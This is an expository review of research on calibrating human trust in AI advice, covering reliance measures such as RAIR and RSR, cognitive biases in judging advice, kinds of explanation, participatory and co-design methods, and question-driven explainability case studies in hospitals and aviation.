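# Participatory and co-design methods for calibrating trust in AI systems

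## What calibrated trust is and how users take part in design

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that rises and falls with how well the system performs. People who work with AI advice often lack calibrated trust, so they follow advice that is wrong or reject advice that is right. Researchers in human-computer interaction have tried to correct both errors. Most of their experiments vary what a screen shows and count how often people then follow the advice. Other work involves users in the design. Designers collect the questions users ask about a system, listen to them think aloud while they work, go through imagined situations with them, and draft explanations with them. Judging whether any of this helps requires a definition of trust and a way to compare trust with the system's record.

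### Trust and reliance

The problem is older than today's AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

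Parasuraman and Riley had already named these failures in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result, and argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

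Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice or leaving the machine in charge. Lee and See linked the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because doing so still seems the best choice.

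Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's capability. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If a system goes from poor to excellent and the user's trust hardly changes, resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A radiologist who trusts a tool on fractures but not on tumours, and trusts it less when the scan is blurred, has highly specific trust. In this more demanding sense of calibration, trust changes from case to case.

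Not everyone uses the word this way. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) traced the idea from the 1980s onwards and found that it had no single definition and that appropriate trust was often confused with appropriate reliance.

The confusion matters because many studies measure trust only with a questionnaire. A trust rating of six out of seven may suit a system that is right in 97 cases out of 100, but it is far too high for one that is right in 60. As *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) points out, trust scores need to be compared with the system's performance. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI, the techniques that generate explanations of AI output and the field that studies them.) The study asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, then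 compared the ratings with how well the system had done. Participants could barely separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so the three questions may have measured one general impression.

Trust scores also don't predict behaviour very well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425, or about 18% of the variation in behaviour). Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

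### Counting what people follow and reject

When researchers know which advice was right, they can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that a person rejects. For example, an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right, and three users see each answer before giving their own.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | All advice followed | Final score |
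|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 78 | 17 | 2.5% | 85% | 95 | 81 |
| User B | 76 | 6 | 5% | 30% | 82 | 90 |
| User C | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% | 80 | 68 |

On a yes/no question, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so User A scores 81, from 78 right answers accepted and 3 wrong ones rejected. User A accepts nearly everything and scores one point more than the AI alone. User B rejects two more right answers than User A but also rejects 11 more wrong ones, and scores 90.

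Following an AI as often as it is right is not enough for calibrated trust; the user also has to tell good advice from bad. User C follows the AI 80% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. But User C follows good and bad advice at the same rate, and so scores 12 points less than the AI alone.

Both shares are needed because a design that makes people warier of all advice lowers over-reliance but raises under-reliance. Over-reliance was common in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where participants overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

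However, these simple shares don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because a person who ends up agreeing with it may have held that view all along. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point about plain agreement, and Schemmer and colleagues designed their measure to address it. They ask people to answer first, then show them the advice, then let them answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. The table follows the comparison by Raees and Papangelis.

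| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Under the simple shares | Under the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
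| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the person changed to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held on:

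RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

User B's results show what the first answer adds to the over-reliance rate. Suppose that on the 20 questions where the AI was wrong, User B was right at first on 15 and kept 14 of those answers. RSR is 14/15, or 93%, and User B had already made five of the six "followed" errors in the first answers. If User B was instead right at first on all 20 and switched to the AI's wrong answer on six, over-reliance is still 30%, but RSR falls to 70%.

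Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not they should have. When the screen highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's classification, RAIR rose to about 39%, a borderline significant difference, and RSR did not change reliably. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

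The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, but this pattern is worth watching for because a single combined score could show no effect.

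Asking for a first answer may itself change how people treat the advice, since Ventura and colleagues note that making users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's output reduces over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Over-reliance could well be higher than the laboratory figures in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. The ratios also leave out every case in which the AI agrees with the person, and at least one important bias operates in those cases.

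### Four biases in judging advice

A user bias is a systematic error in how a person judges AI advice, and is separate from bias in a model or its data. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* that such errors can make a system look more or less trustworthy than it is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with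 an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct first judgement for a wrong one after seeing faulty AI output.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to early information, such as a number on a screen. A common measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from a first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI figure of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the statistical model that Rosbach and colleagues fitted, the AI's figure counted nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. They call this anchoring, but they also say that a weight of about one half is generally a rational use of independent and well-meant advice, so the number alone does not show that the experts erred.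 They also found that the weight grew under time pressure, which is more worrying because the advice was no better and the experts had less time to check it.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 lay people chose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms, heard a spoken AI recommendation and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the recommendation contradicted their choice and in 1.2% of trials where it agreed. This gap does not prove bias, because people have more reason to reconsider after a disagreement and the study did not score any diagnosis as correct. The confidence ratings are better evidence because they rose after agreement and barely moved after contradiction. They still need careful interpretation, since many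 participants were rating a new diagnosis after a contradiction, not their first.

The danger is clearest when person and machine make the same mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied this "false confirmation" with the same tumour-cell task. Experts aligned more closely with the AI when its estimate mirrored their own flawed one. This is the first row in the table of eight sequences, where the person's initial decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision are all wrong. RAIR and RSR leave out that row, so a study that reports only those two ratios cannot detect false confirmation.

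*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), drawing on experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, describes algorithm aversion as losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. This leads to under-reliance. For example, a shop manager might stop using a forecasting tool after one bad week but keep consulting a colleague whose forecasts were just as wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) notes that task difficulty and the person's knowledge of AI influence whether aversion or automation bias is stronger, so the same correction will not suit every group of users.

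### Five kinds of explanation

Designers most often address these errors with explanations, meaning information about why or how a system produces its output. The skin-lesion system that Ventura and colleagues studied is an example, though it used only some of the five kinds of explanation.

A local explanation concerns a single output. For example, the skin-lesion system displayed a saliency map, an overlay on the photograph that marks the areas that most influenced the prediction. The hotel-review experiment did the equivalent for text by highlighting words. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by listing which features of a mole generally influence predictions most.

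A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the system would have classed a mole as harmless if its border had been more regular. An example-based explanation shows similar cases with known outcomes alongside the new one, such as earlier photographs of moles with their laboratory results.

The fifth kind is confidence, a number or phrase that indicates how sure or how dependable a prediction is. It gives no reasons, but interfaces often show it alongside explanations, and users often want it. A single number can mislead. The skin-lesion system gave a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a separate reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those in the training data. One image had a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. A user who saw only the melanoma score would not have known that the prediction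 was unreliable.

These kinds of explanation overlap, since most counterfactuals are also local, but they answer different questions, such as "Why this result?", "How sure is it?" and "What would have to change?" An explanation can also reinforce the biases it should correct. Rosbach and colleagues report an experiment on hospital admissions for COVID-19 in which participants used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, and kept to those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. A designer therefore needs to learn both what users ask and what they do with the answers.

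### Who decides, and whose trust changes

There are several ways to learn this from users. Their names are often used loosely, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by who decides. For example, a hospital might introduce an AI tool that ranks patients by urgency. In user research, the designers interview nurses or watch them work, then decide what to build. In co-design, nurses and designers sketch the screen together, but the hospital or the vendor may still overrule them. In participatory design, the nurses share in the decisions, which may include whether the hospital should have the tool at all.

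Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace participatory design to projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, and say its aim is to give people power over the technology they work with. They acknowledge that its techniques overlap with those of co-design. A workshop with paper and pens looks much the same in either, so a study described as participatory may not have let its participants decide anything.

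Four techniques recur in work on trust. In question collection, researchers gather the questions users would ask an AI system and use them to choose its explanations. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they work with the system's advice, so an observer can hear where they go wrong. In scenario work, users and designers write or extend concrete stories of the system in use, including stories in which it fails. In a co-design workshop, users and designers meet to sketch, compare and revise explanations or whole interfaces.

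Any of the four could improve calibration indirectly, by improving the design, or directly, by changing how participants use the tool. Suppose researchers learn from think-aloud sessions that nurses read "90% confidence" as a 90% chance that the patient is seriously ill. The designers change the label, which helps even nurses who took no part in the research to use the tool better. For a direct effect, suppose a nurse spends an afternoon working through cases in which the tool fails. Back on the ward, she checks its advice more carefully in those cases, although nothing on the screen has changed.

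The indirect and direct routes need different tests. To test the indirect route, researchers have to compare the old and new designs among people who did not help make the new one. To test the direct route, they have to compare participants with similar non-participants using the same system. In both tests, the system must sometimes give wrong advice, and researchers must count responses to right and wrong advice separately. A higher trust score at the end of a workshop is not enough for either test, because participants may have learned when the system works or may only have grown fond of something they helped make.

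## Theories of why involving users should improve calibration

The argument for the indirect route, in which users help designers build a better interface, has four premises:

1. Errors of trust have identifiable causes in how people reason.
2. What users do and say reveals those causes.
3. Designers can match a feature of the interface to each cause.
4. The feature then reduces the error.

The nurses' trust was poorly calibrated because they misread the "90% confidence" label. Thinking aloud reveals the misreading, and clearer wording addresses it, so the nurses should then accept fewer wrong rankings. If any of these steps fails, their trust will not better match the tool's reliability.

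### What would refute each premise

The premise that errors of trust have identifiable causes needs testing, because the errors could be mostly noise. Even a real cause is easy to mistake for another. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people over-relied less when explanations were given as highlights than as written text, which was harder to take in. Some people may therefore follow wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort, in which case a designer who tried to correct a bias would be addressing the wrong problem.

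Psychologists also disagree about whether biases are errors at all. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a review of 127 papers from human-computer interaction (HCI), cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that mental shortcuts can be both fast and rational. Evidence about AI advice is limited. Only 26 of the 127 papers dealt with human-AI interaction, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that few studies have directly tested how a specific human bias affects decisions made with AI.

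The claim that users reveal the causes of poorly calibrated trust is also empirical. It would be false if what users say and do misled designers about what drives users' decisions. Pareek and colleagues point out that biases generally work automatically and outside awareness, so asking a nurse whether she is anchoring on the tool's number is of little use.

People can also mispredict their own choices. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied an AI tool that helps pilots decide where to land in an emergency. They first asked four pilots what they would do if a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The four said they would fly to Faro or turn back to Tenerife, because they preferred to stay within Europe. When 32 other pilots met the same emergency in a flight simulator, 31 chose Casablanca, about ten minutes closer than Faro. The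 discussion was still useful for learning what matters to pilots, because the four raised, unprompted, a traffic problem that the tool ignored in another scenario.

The claim that designers can match a feature to each cause rests more on theory than on observation, and it could turn out to be false. A feature that corrects one bias might strengthen another. Boonprakong and colleagues also found that researchers use inconsistent names for biases, so two teams could see the same error, label it differently and build different features.

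Only an experiment can establish that the feature reduces the error. The premise would be false if users of the new design followed as much wrong advice as before, or if they rejected so much more correct advice that they gained nothing overall. Boonprakong and colleagues give reasons to expect some failures: corrections for bias may fade, may not carry over to other settings, and may even make the bias worse.

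Even if all four premises hold, involving users may contribute little to any improvement in calibration, because designers could learn the causes of miscalibrated trust from a psychology textbook instead of from users.

### Matching explanations to biases

In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) started from philosophy, psychology and research on medical decisions, and linked how people reason to the explanations that software can produce. On this account, people seek explanations to narrow down the causes of an event and to predict what will happen next. A careful doctor forms a hypothesis, works out what else should be true if it is right, and looks for findings that would refute it. Fast, intuitive thinking can interfere with each step. Wang and colleagues took four biases from a review of errors in intensive care and proposed explanation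 features for each.

The framework links confirmation bias to the order in which an interface presents information. A doctor who first sees "shock: 85%" may look for signs of shock and give less thought to other diagnoses. Expert doctors tend to reason from the findings to a diagnosis. The framework therefore has the interface show the patient's vital signs, and how each one influenced the AI, before the predicted diagnosis. Many designers instead put the prediction and its confidence first, with the details a click away.

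Another link concerns availability bias, the tendency to think that memorable events are more common than they are. A doctor who recently lost a patient to a rare condition may start to see it everywhere. The matching feature is the base rate, meaning how often the condition occurs among patients in general. Suppose that 2% of patients have the condition, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a patient with the sign has the condition:

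(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.14, or 14%

A doctor who ignored the 2% could easily guess closer to 80%. The AI's confidence corresponds to the calculated 14%, so showing only the confidence leaves out the 2%, the figure that corrects the bias.

Wang and colleagues proposed countering anchoring by showing what would have to change for the AI to reach another diagnosis. To counter representativeness bias, in which a doctor judges by a superficial resemblance to earlier cases, they proposed showing typical past patients with the differences marked.

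They then built a tool that predicts the conditions of intensive-care patients from their first 24 hours of data, and tried it with 14 clinicians. Each spent about 30 minutes diagnosing one or two real cases while thinking aloud. Wang and colleagues call this co-design, but in the terms used earlier the sessions were closer to user research, because the team had chosen the biases and drawn up the explanations before these clinicians took part.

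Most of the clinicians avoided the AI's prediction until they had made their own diagnosis, which fits the advice to show findings first. After seeing the AI get the first patient right, one clinician started from its predictions for the second and reached faulty diagnoses. The framework predicts this error, though this is only one case.

The clinicians also improved on the textbook by wanting to know how common a condition was among patients like the one in front of them, rather than among patients in general. If 20% of patients of the same age and history have the condition, the same warning sign raises the chance to 67%, compared with 14% using the general rate. The clinicians distrusted scores of how similar two patients were, and one found it contradictory that two blood-pressure readings pushed a prediction in opposite directions. Users contributed most here by helping to match features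 to the causes of errors. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the features reduce errors, because they had no comparison group and left wrong predictions outside the scope of the study.

### Why people skip explanations, and what friction should do

A well-matched explanation doesn't help a user who doesn't read it. Researchers who have watched medical staff skip explanations often turn to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message, and *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) starts from the premise that how likely people are to do this depends on the situation.

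People who take the model's central route think carefully, and the quality of the argument determines whether it persuades them. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number and length of the arguments. A busy nurse might accept a ranking because six reasons and a chart appear beside it, without reading any of them. The explanation would then increase her trust without giving her grounds for it.

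Expectations, personal relevance and knowledge may all affect whether people take the central route. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) cites earlier work suggesting that users think carefully about a system only when it violates their expectations. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) adds that people are more likely to think carefully when a topic matters to them and they know it well.

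Friction is an interface feature that deliberately slows users down so that they think before accepting advice. For example, the triage tool could hide its ranking until the nurse has entered her own. If friction moves nurses to the central route, the quality of the reasons should affect their decisions more, so they should reject more of the advice that has weak reasons and keep accepting advice that has good ones. If they reject more of both, friction has made them warier but no better at telling good reasons from weak ones.

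Under this model, friction might still fail, because careful thought takes motivation and ability, which a pause doesn't supply. A nurse who just waits for the button to light up gains nothing from the pause. In *Graphionale* (2026), diagrams of an AI's reasoning reduced over-trust on verbal reasoning questions only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Even careful readers may reach the wrong answer, since the AI may give a plausible argument for wrong advice.

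Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a rival theory in which persuasion has a single route. They argued that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people rely on whichever is easier to process. This suggests a different remedy: making good evidence as easy to use as a cue. Vasconcelos et al. found that highlights had an advantage over written text, which fits this theory. Experiments can compare the two remedies by slowing down one group of users and giving another group a quicker way to check.

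### How taking part could change trust

Three psychological theories could explain the direct route, in which taking part changes the participant, but they differ on whether the change would be an improvement.

The first theory is that people learn by explaining things to themselves. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues, school pupils who were asked to explain each sentence of a biology text to themselves learned more than pupils who read the text twice. A nurse who has to explain why a tool ranked a patient low may also discover what she doesn't understand about the tool. If the researchers then tell her that the ranking was wrong, she learns something about when to doubt the tool. She can only learn this if the session includes failures. The clinician in Wang and colleagues' study who saw one correct prediction learned to rely on the AI just before it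 led to a mistake.

Procedural justice is the idea that people accept decisions more readily when they think the process was fair, and they think so largely when they have had a say. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind and colleagues found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could voice an opinion, even when they spoke after the decision and could not change it. A workshop could therefore increase nurses' trust in a tool even if the designers ignored every suggestion.

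People also become attached to what they have helped make. Michael Norton and colleagues called this the "IKEA effect" in 2012, after finding that people who had assembled a plain storage box offered more money for it than people who received the same box already assembled. A nurse who sketched part of an AI tool's screen may value the tool more for that reason alone.

Theories based on learning predict that involving users will improve calibration, while those based on fairness or attachment predict that it will increase trust whether or not the system is reliable. The invented figures below show the difference for a nurse whose tool is right 80% of the time.

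| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workshop | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| After, if she has learned when the tool fails | 85% | 25% | 73% |
| After, if she feels fairly treated or attached | 90% | 65% | 85% |

Learning halves the user's over-reliance but hardly changes how much advice she follows overall, so measuring only total reliance would make the effective workshop look useless. Fairness and attachment can still help when people wrongly distrust a reliable tool, but they would increase trust in an unreliable one just as readily.

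Experiments could also separate the effects of fairness and attachment on trust. If fairness raises trust, it should do so even among nurses who had a proper hearing but didn't help make the design. If attachment raises trust, nurses should trust the design they worked on more than an equally good one from another ward.

### Letting users adapt the AI instead

Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023), in *Designing AI for Appropriation Will Calibrate Trust*, argue that designers should not make calibration their main goal because too many things disturb it, including a user's personality, the first few results they see, the wording of an explanation and the system's name. Experts such as doctors and pilots often lack both the time and the desire to decide in each case how much to trust an AI.

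Zhang, Liu and Butz recommend designing for appropriation, which means letting people use a system for their own purposes, including ones the designer never considered. A system that delivers a finished answer makes this hard. Social workers who screen reports of child maltreatment may know how the people in a case are related, but they have no way to combine that knowledge with a single risk score. Zhang, Liu and Butz prefer systems that help with parts of the task, such as Elicit, a research tool. It extracts answers to questions such as how many participants a study had, with links so that the user can check them, rather than rating how trustworthy the paper is. People who work this way encounter the AI's mistakes in small parts of the task, and calibrated trust should follow as a side effect.

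The best reply is that people can trust even a small piece of help too much. The evidence comes from the study of pilots that Zhang, Liu and Butz themselves ran with other colleagues a year later. Eight pilots used a tool that recommended airports, eight used one that only highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, eight had both, and eight had a plain table of information with no AI. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed, and the obvious alternative, Hanover, was filling up with other diverted planes. The tool did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only the information in its table.

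Six of the eight pilots given only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, as did four of those given only highlights, three of those given both, and one of those given no AI. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and groups of eight are too small to show whether highlights were safer than recommendations. The pilots' comments help explain how highlights could mislead. Berlin was a better choice, but the tool marked its slightly wet runways in red, and several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe.

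Zhang, Liu and Butz concede that appropriation does not remove the need for calibration, because users still have to judge each hint and remember what the system leaves out. Appropriation and calibration also require much of the same information. More than half of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the tool took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. A pilot needs that answer both to fit the tool into their own plan and to know how far to trust the number.

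## Interviews and surveys that collect users' questions to an AI system

In question-driven explainability, designers collect the questions that users ask, or would ask, about an AI system and choose explanations that answer them. For example, when pilots ask whether a fuel figure includes the final reserve, the designer learns of something that needs explaining on the screen. Designers usually collect these questions through interviews and surveys, which cost little and don't require a finished product. Researchers know a fair amount about how many questions each method yields, but much less about whether answering them helps people tell good advice from bad.

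### From question types to the XAI Question Bank

The approach is older than the current wave of AI. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey described to people online software that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a phone that goes silent in a meeting, and collected their questions. People asked what the system had sensed or done, how it worked, why it had acted, why it hadn't done something else, what it would do if circumstances changed, how certain it was, and how to control it. Sorting questions into types is useful because each type needs a different answer. For example, explaining why the phone went silent does not tell its owner how to make it ring next time.

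In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) adapted these types to machine learning by listing the kinds of explanation that existing techniques could produce and identifying the question each one answered. "How", "why", "why not" and "what if" came from Lim and Dey. Existing techniques could also answer "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different result) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the result). Questions about input (meaning the training data), output and performance brought the total to nine categories. The XAI Question Bank lists typical questions in each category and now has about 50.

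Liao and her co-authors then interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM. Each picked an AI product they had worked on, listed the questions its users would ask, and went through the categories on cards. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them (73%) fitted the question bank. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that made sense for only one product, such as a request to summarise an article. They added five forms of question under "others" based on the remaining 24, such as how the system changes over time and what a technical term means.

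The designers often ranked "why" questions first, because users ask these whenever a result surprises them. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance last. Several thought accuracy figures would mean little to lay users, and that no one could tell from a confidence score what to do next.

A team that worries about putting users off could misuse this method by collecting honest questions and then choosing the most reassuring answers. One designer of a medical imaging system wanted explanations to warn users where the system fails. But Liao and colleagues observe that product teams more often worry that users trust a system too little, and want explanations that will increase adoption. Some designers feared that too much openness would expose odd cases and put users off.

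### Matching questions to explanations

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a design process built around the question bank, with four steps: collect users' questions, group and rank them, match them to explanation techniques, and then design and evaluate. For the third step, the paper provides a guide to which techniques answer which questions. The table below condenses that guide, with invented questions about the hospital tool that ranks patients by urgency.

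| Category | A nurse's question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which patients did the tool learn from? | The source, size, coverage and possible biases of the training data |
| Output | What does the ranking cover, and how should I use it? | A description of the output's scope and its place in the work |
| Performance | When is it likely to be wrong? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, known limitations |
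| How | How does it rank patients in general? | The features that count most overall, or a simplified set of rules |
| Why | Why is this patient third? | The features that most affected her rank, or similar patients with the same result |
| Why not | Why isn't she first? | What would have to differ for her to be first, or typical patients who were |
| What if | What if her blood pressure drops? | The new prediction after that change |
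| How to be that | What would move her down the list? | The smallest changes that would alter the result |
| How to still be this | How far could her readings shift without changing her rank? | The range of values that gives the same result |

An explanation can answer the right question but misdescribe how the model works, because many of these techniques use a separate algorithm to explain a prediction the model has already made. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) reuse several of the bank's question types in a checklist for assessing systems, but they also ask how reliable the explanations are and how the developers know. They argue that an invented reason could be worse than none. For calibrating trust, checking reliability matters at least as much as choosing the right question, since a nurse who receives a plausible but false explanation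 for a wrong ranking has more reason to accept the ranking.

### A hospital case, step by step

Liao and colleagues illustrate the process with a 2020 project. A team at their company worked with a large hospital on a system to predict which patients risked an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses took part in the interviews, four of them from the company.

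The interviewers first asked how the clinicians already assessed risk and how an AI system might help. They then asked what the clinicians would want to understand about such a system and what questions it would have to answer for them to trust it. For each question a clinician raised, they asked why the clinician wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. The nine clinicians raised 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The one who raised twelve had worked extensively with AI, and Liao and colleagues noticed that such experience affected the number and range of questions.

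The team then grouped the questions and ranked the groups by size. All nine clinicians asked why a patient was at risk. Six asked how to reduce the risk, which is a "how to be that" question. Five asked about the training data and four about performance. Those four didn't mention standard accuracy measures in their performance questions. They wanted to know, for example, which patients the system might work worse for.

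These priorities differ from those the IBM designers reported the year before, when they mentioned only three questions of the "what if" and "how to be" kinds across all their products. A hospital tool may not be typical of those products, but the difference is a good reason to ask users directly when a team can reach them.

Ranking questions by how often people ask them is risky for calibrating trust. Everyone may want to know why a patient is at risk, while only one clinician thinks to ask about a group of patients for whom the system fails. Liao and colleagues also allow teams to vote on priorities, weighing value to users against feasibility, but neither method guarantees that teams will prioritize the rare question that would prevent the most harmful errors.

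The team also drew up five requirements from the clinicians' reasons for asking. The design should help clinicians discover information about a patient, choose next steps, decide whether a patient needs more of their time, judge the reliability of a particular prediction, and feel more confident in using the system. The fourth requirement describes case-by-case calibration, but the fifth could work against it because a design can also increase confidence in an unreliable system.

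In the matching step, the team answered "why" questions with a chart of the features that most affected each patient's risk. For "how to be that" questions, it chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, an algorithm that finds which changes to a patient's data would most alter the prediction. A pop-up window described the training data, including what was missing from it.

It was harder to answer the clinicians' question about where the system was less reliable. The engineers doubted that they could give an accurate general description, so they displayed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. This is useful, but it doesn't answer the question. The clinicians had asked about patients unlike those in the training data, and for such patients a model's uncertainty can be low even when its prediction is wrong.

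The first design did not meet the requirement to help clinicians choose next steps. It listed features whose absence would lower the predicted risk, including some that can't be changed, such as a past visit to the emergency department. One clinician had already complained in an interview, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that can't change, and medical experts helped link the rest to actions, such as programmes for quitting smoking and a vaccine order for pneumonia risk.

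The redesign is more useful, but it can introduce a new error. The algorithm finds changes that would alter the model's prediction, but those changes may not improve the patient's health. If patients who take a certain drug are often very ill, a model may learn to treat the drug as a sign of risk. The algorithm could then suggest stopping the drug, which could make the patient worse. Expert review of the suggestions reduces this danger, but clinicians still need to know that they are based on what changes the model's prediction.

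Liao and colleagues recommend asking users to rate a design against each requirement and discuss the gaps. The team took its design back to the clinicians who had supplied the questions, but withheld the final system and the last round of user research as proprietary. They published no count of how often clinicians followed correct and incorrect predictions, so the case shows how questions can shape an interface but not whether clinicians' trust was calibrated.

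### How many questions each method yields

*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, Obaidi and others, 2025) compared interviews, focus groups and an online survey at a large German IT consulting company. Employees said what they wanted explained about a web-based personnel management program. The study included 18 interviews and two focus groups of six people. Of 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers.

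The researchers also varied when people saw a list of categories of things that software might explain, such as its behaviour, its terminology or its handling of private data. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the list at the start. The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey answered open questions first, then saw the list and could add to their answers. The table gives the results for those who answered open questions first. Its count of distinct needs leaves out repeats, and its hours include the interviewer's or moderator's time.

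| | People | Distinct needs | Distinct needs per person | Hours of work | Distinct needs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 | 11 h 35 min | 11.5 |
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 | 6 h 4 min | 4.5 |
| Survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 | 39 h 1 min | 9.3 |

The hourly rates here come from the raw counts, because the paper prints them in clock notation, with 11.5 as "11:29".

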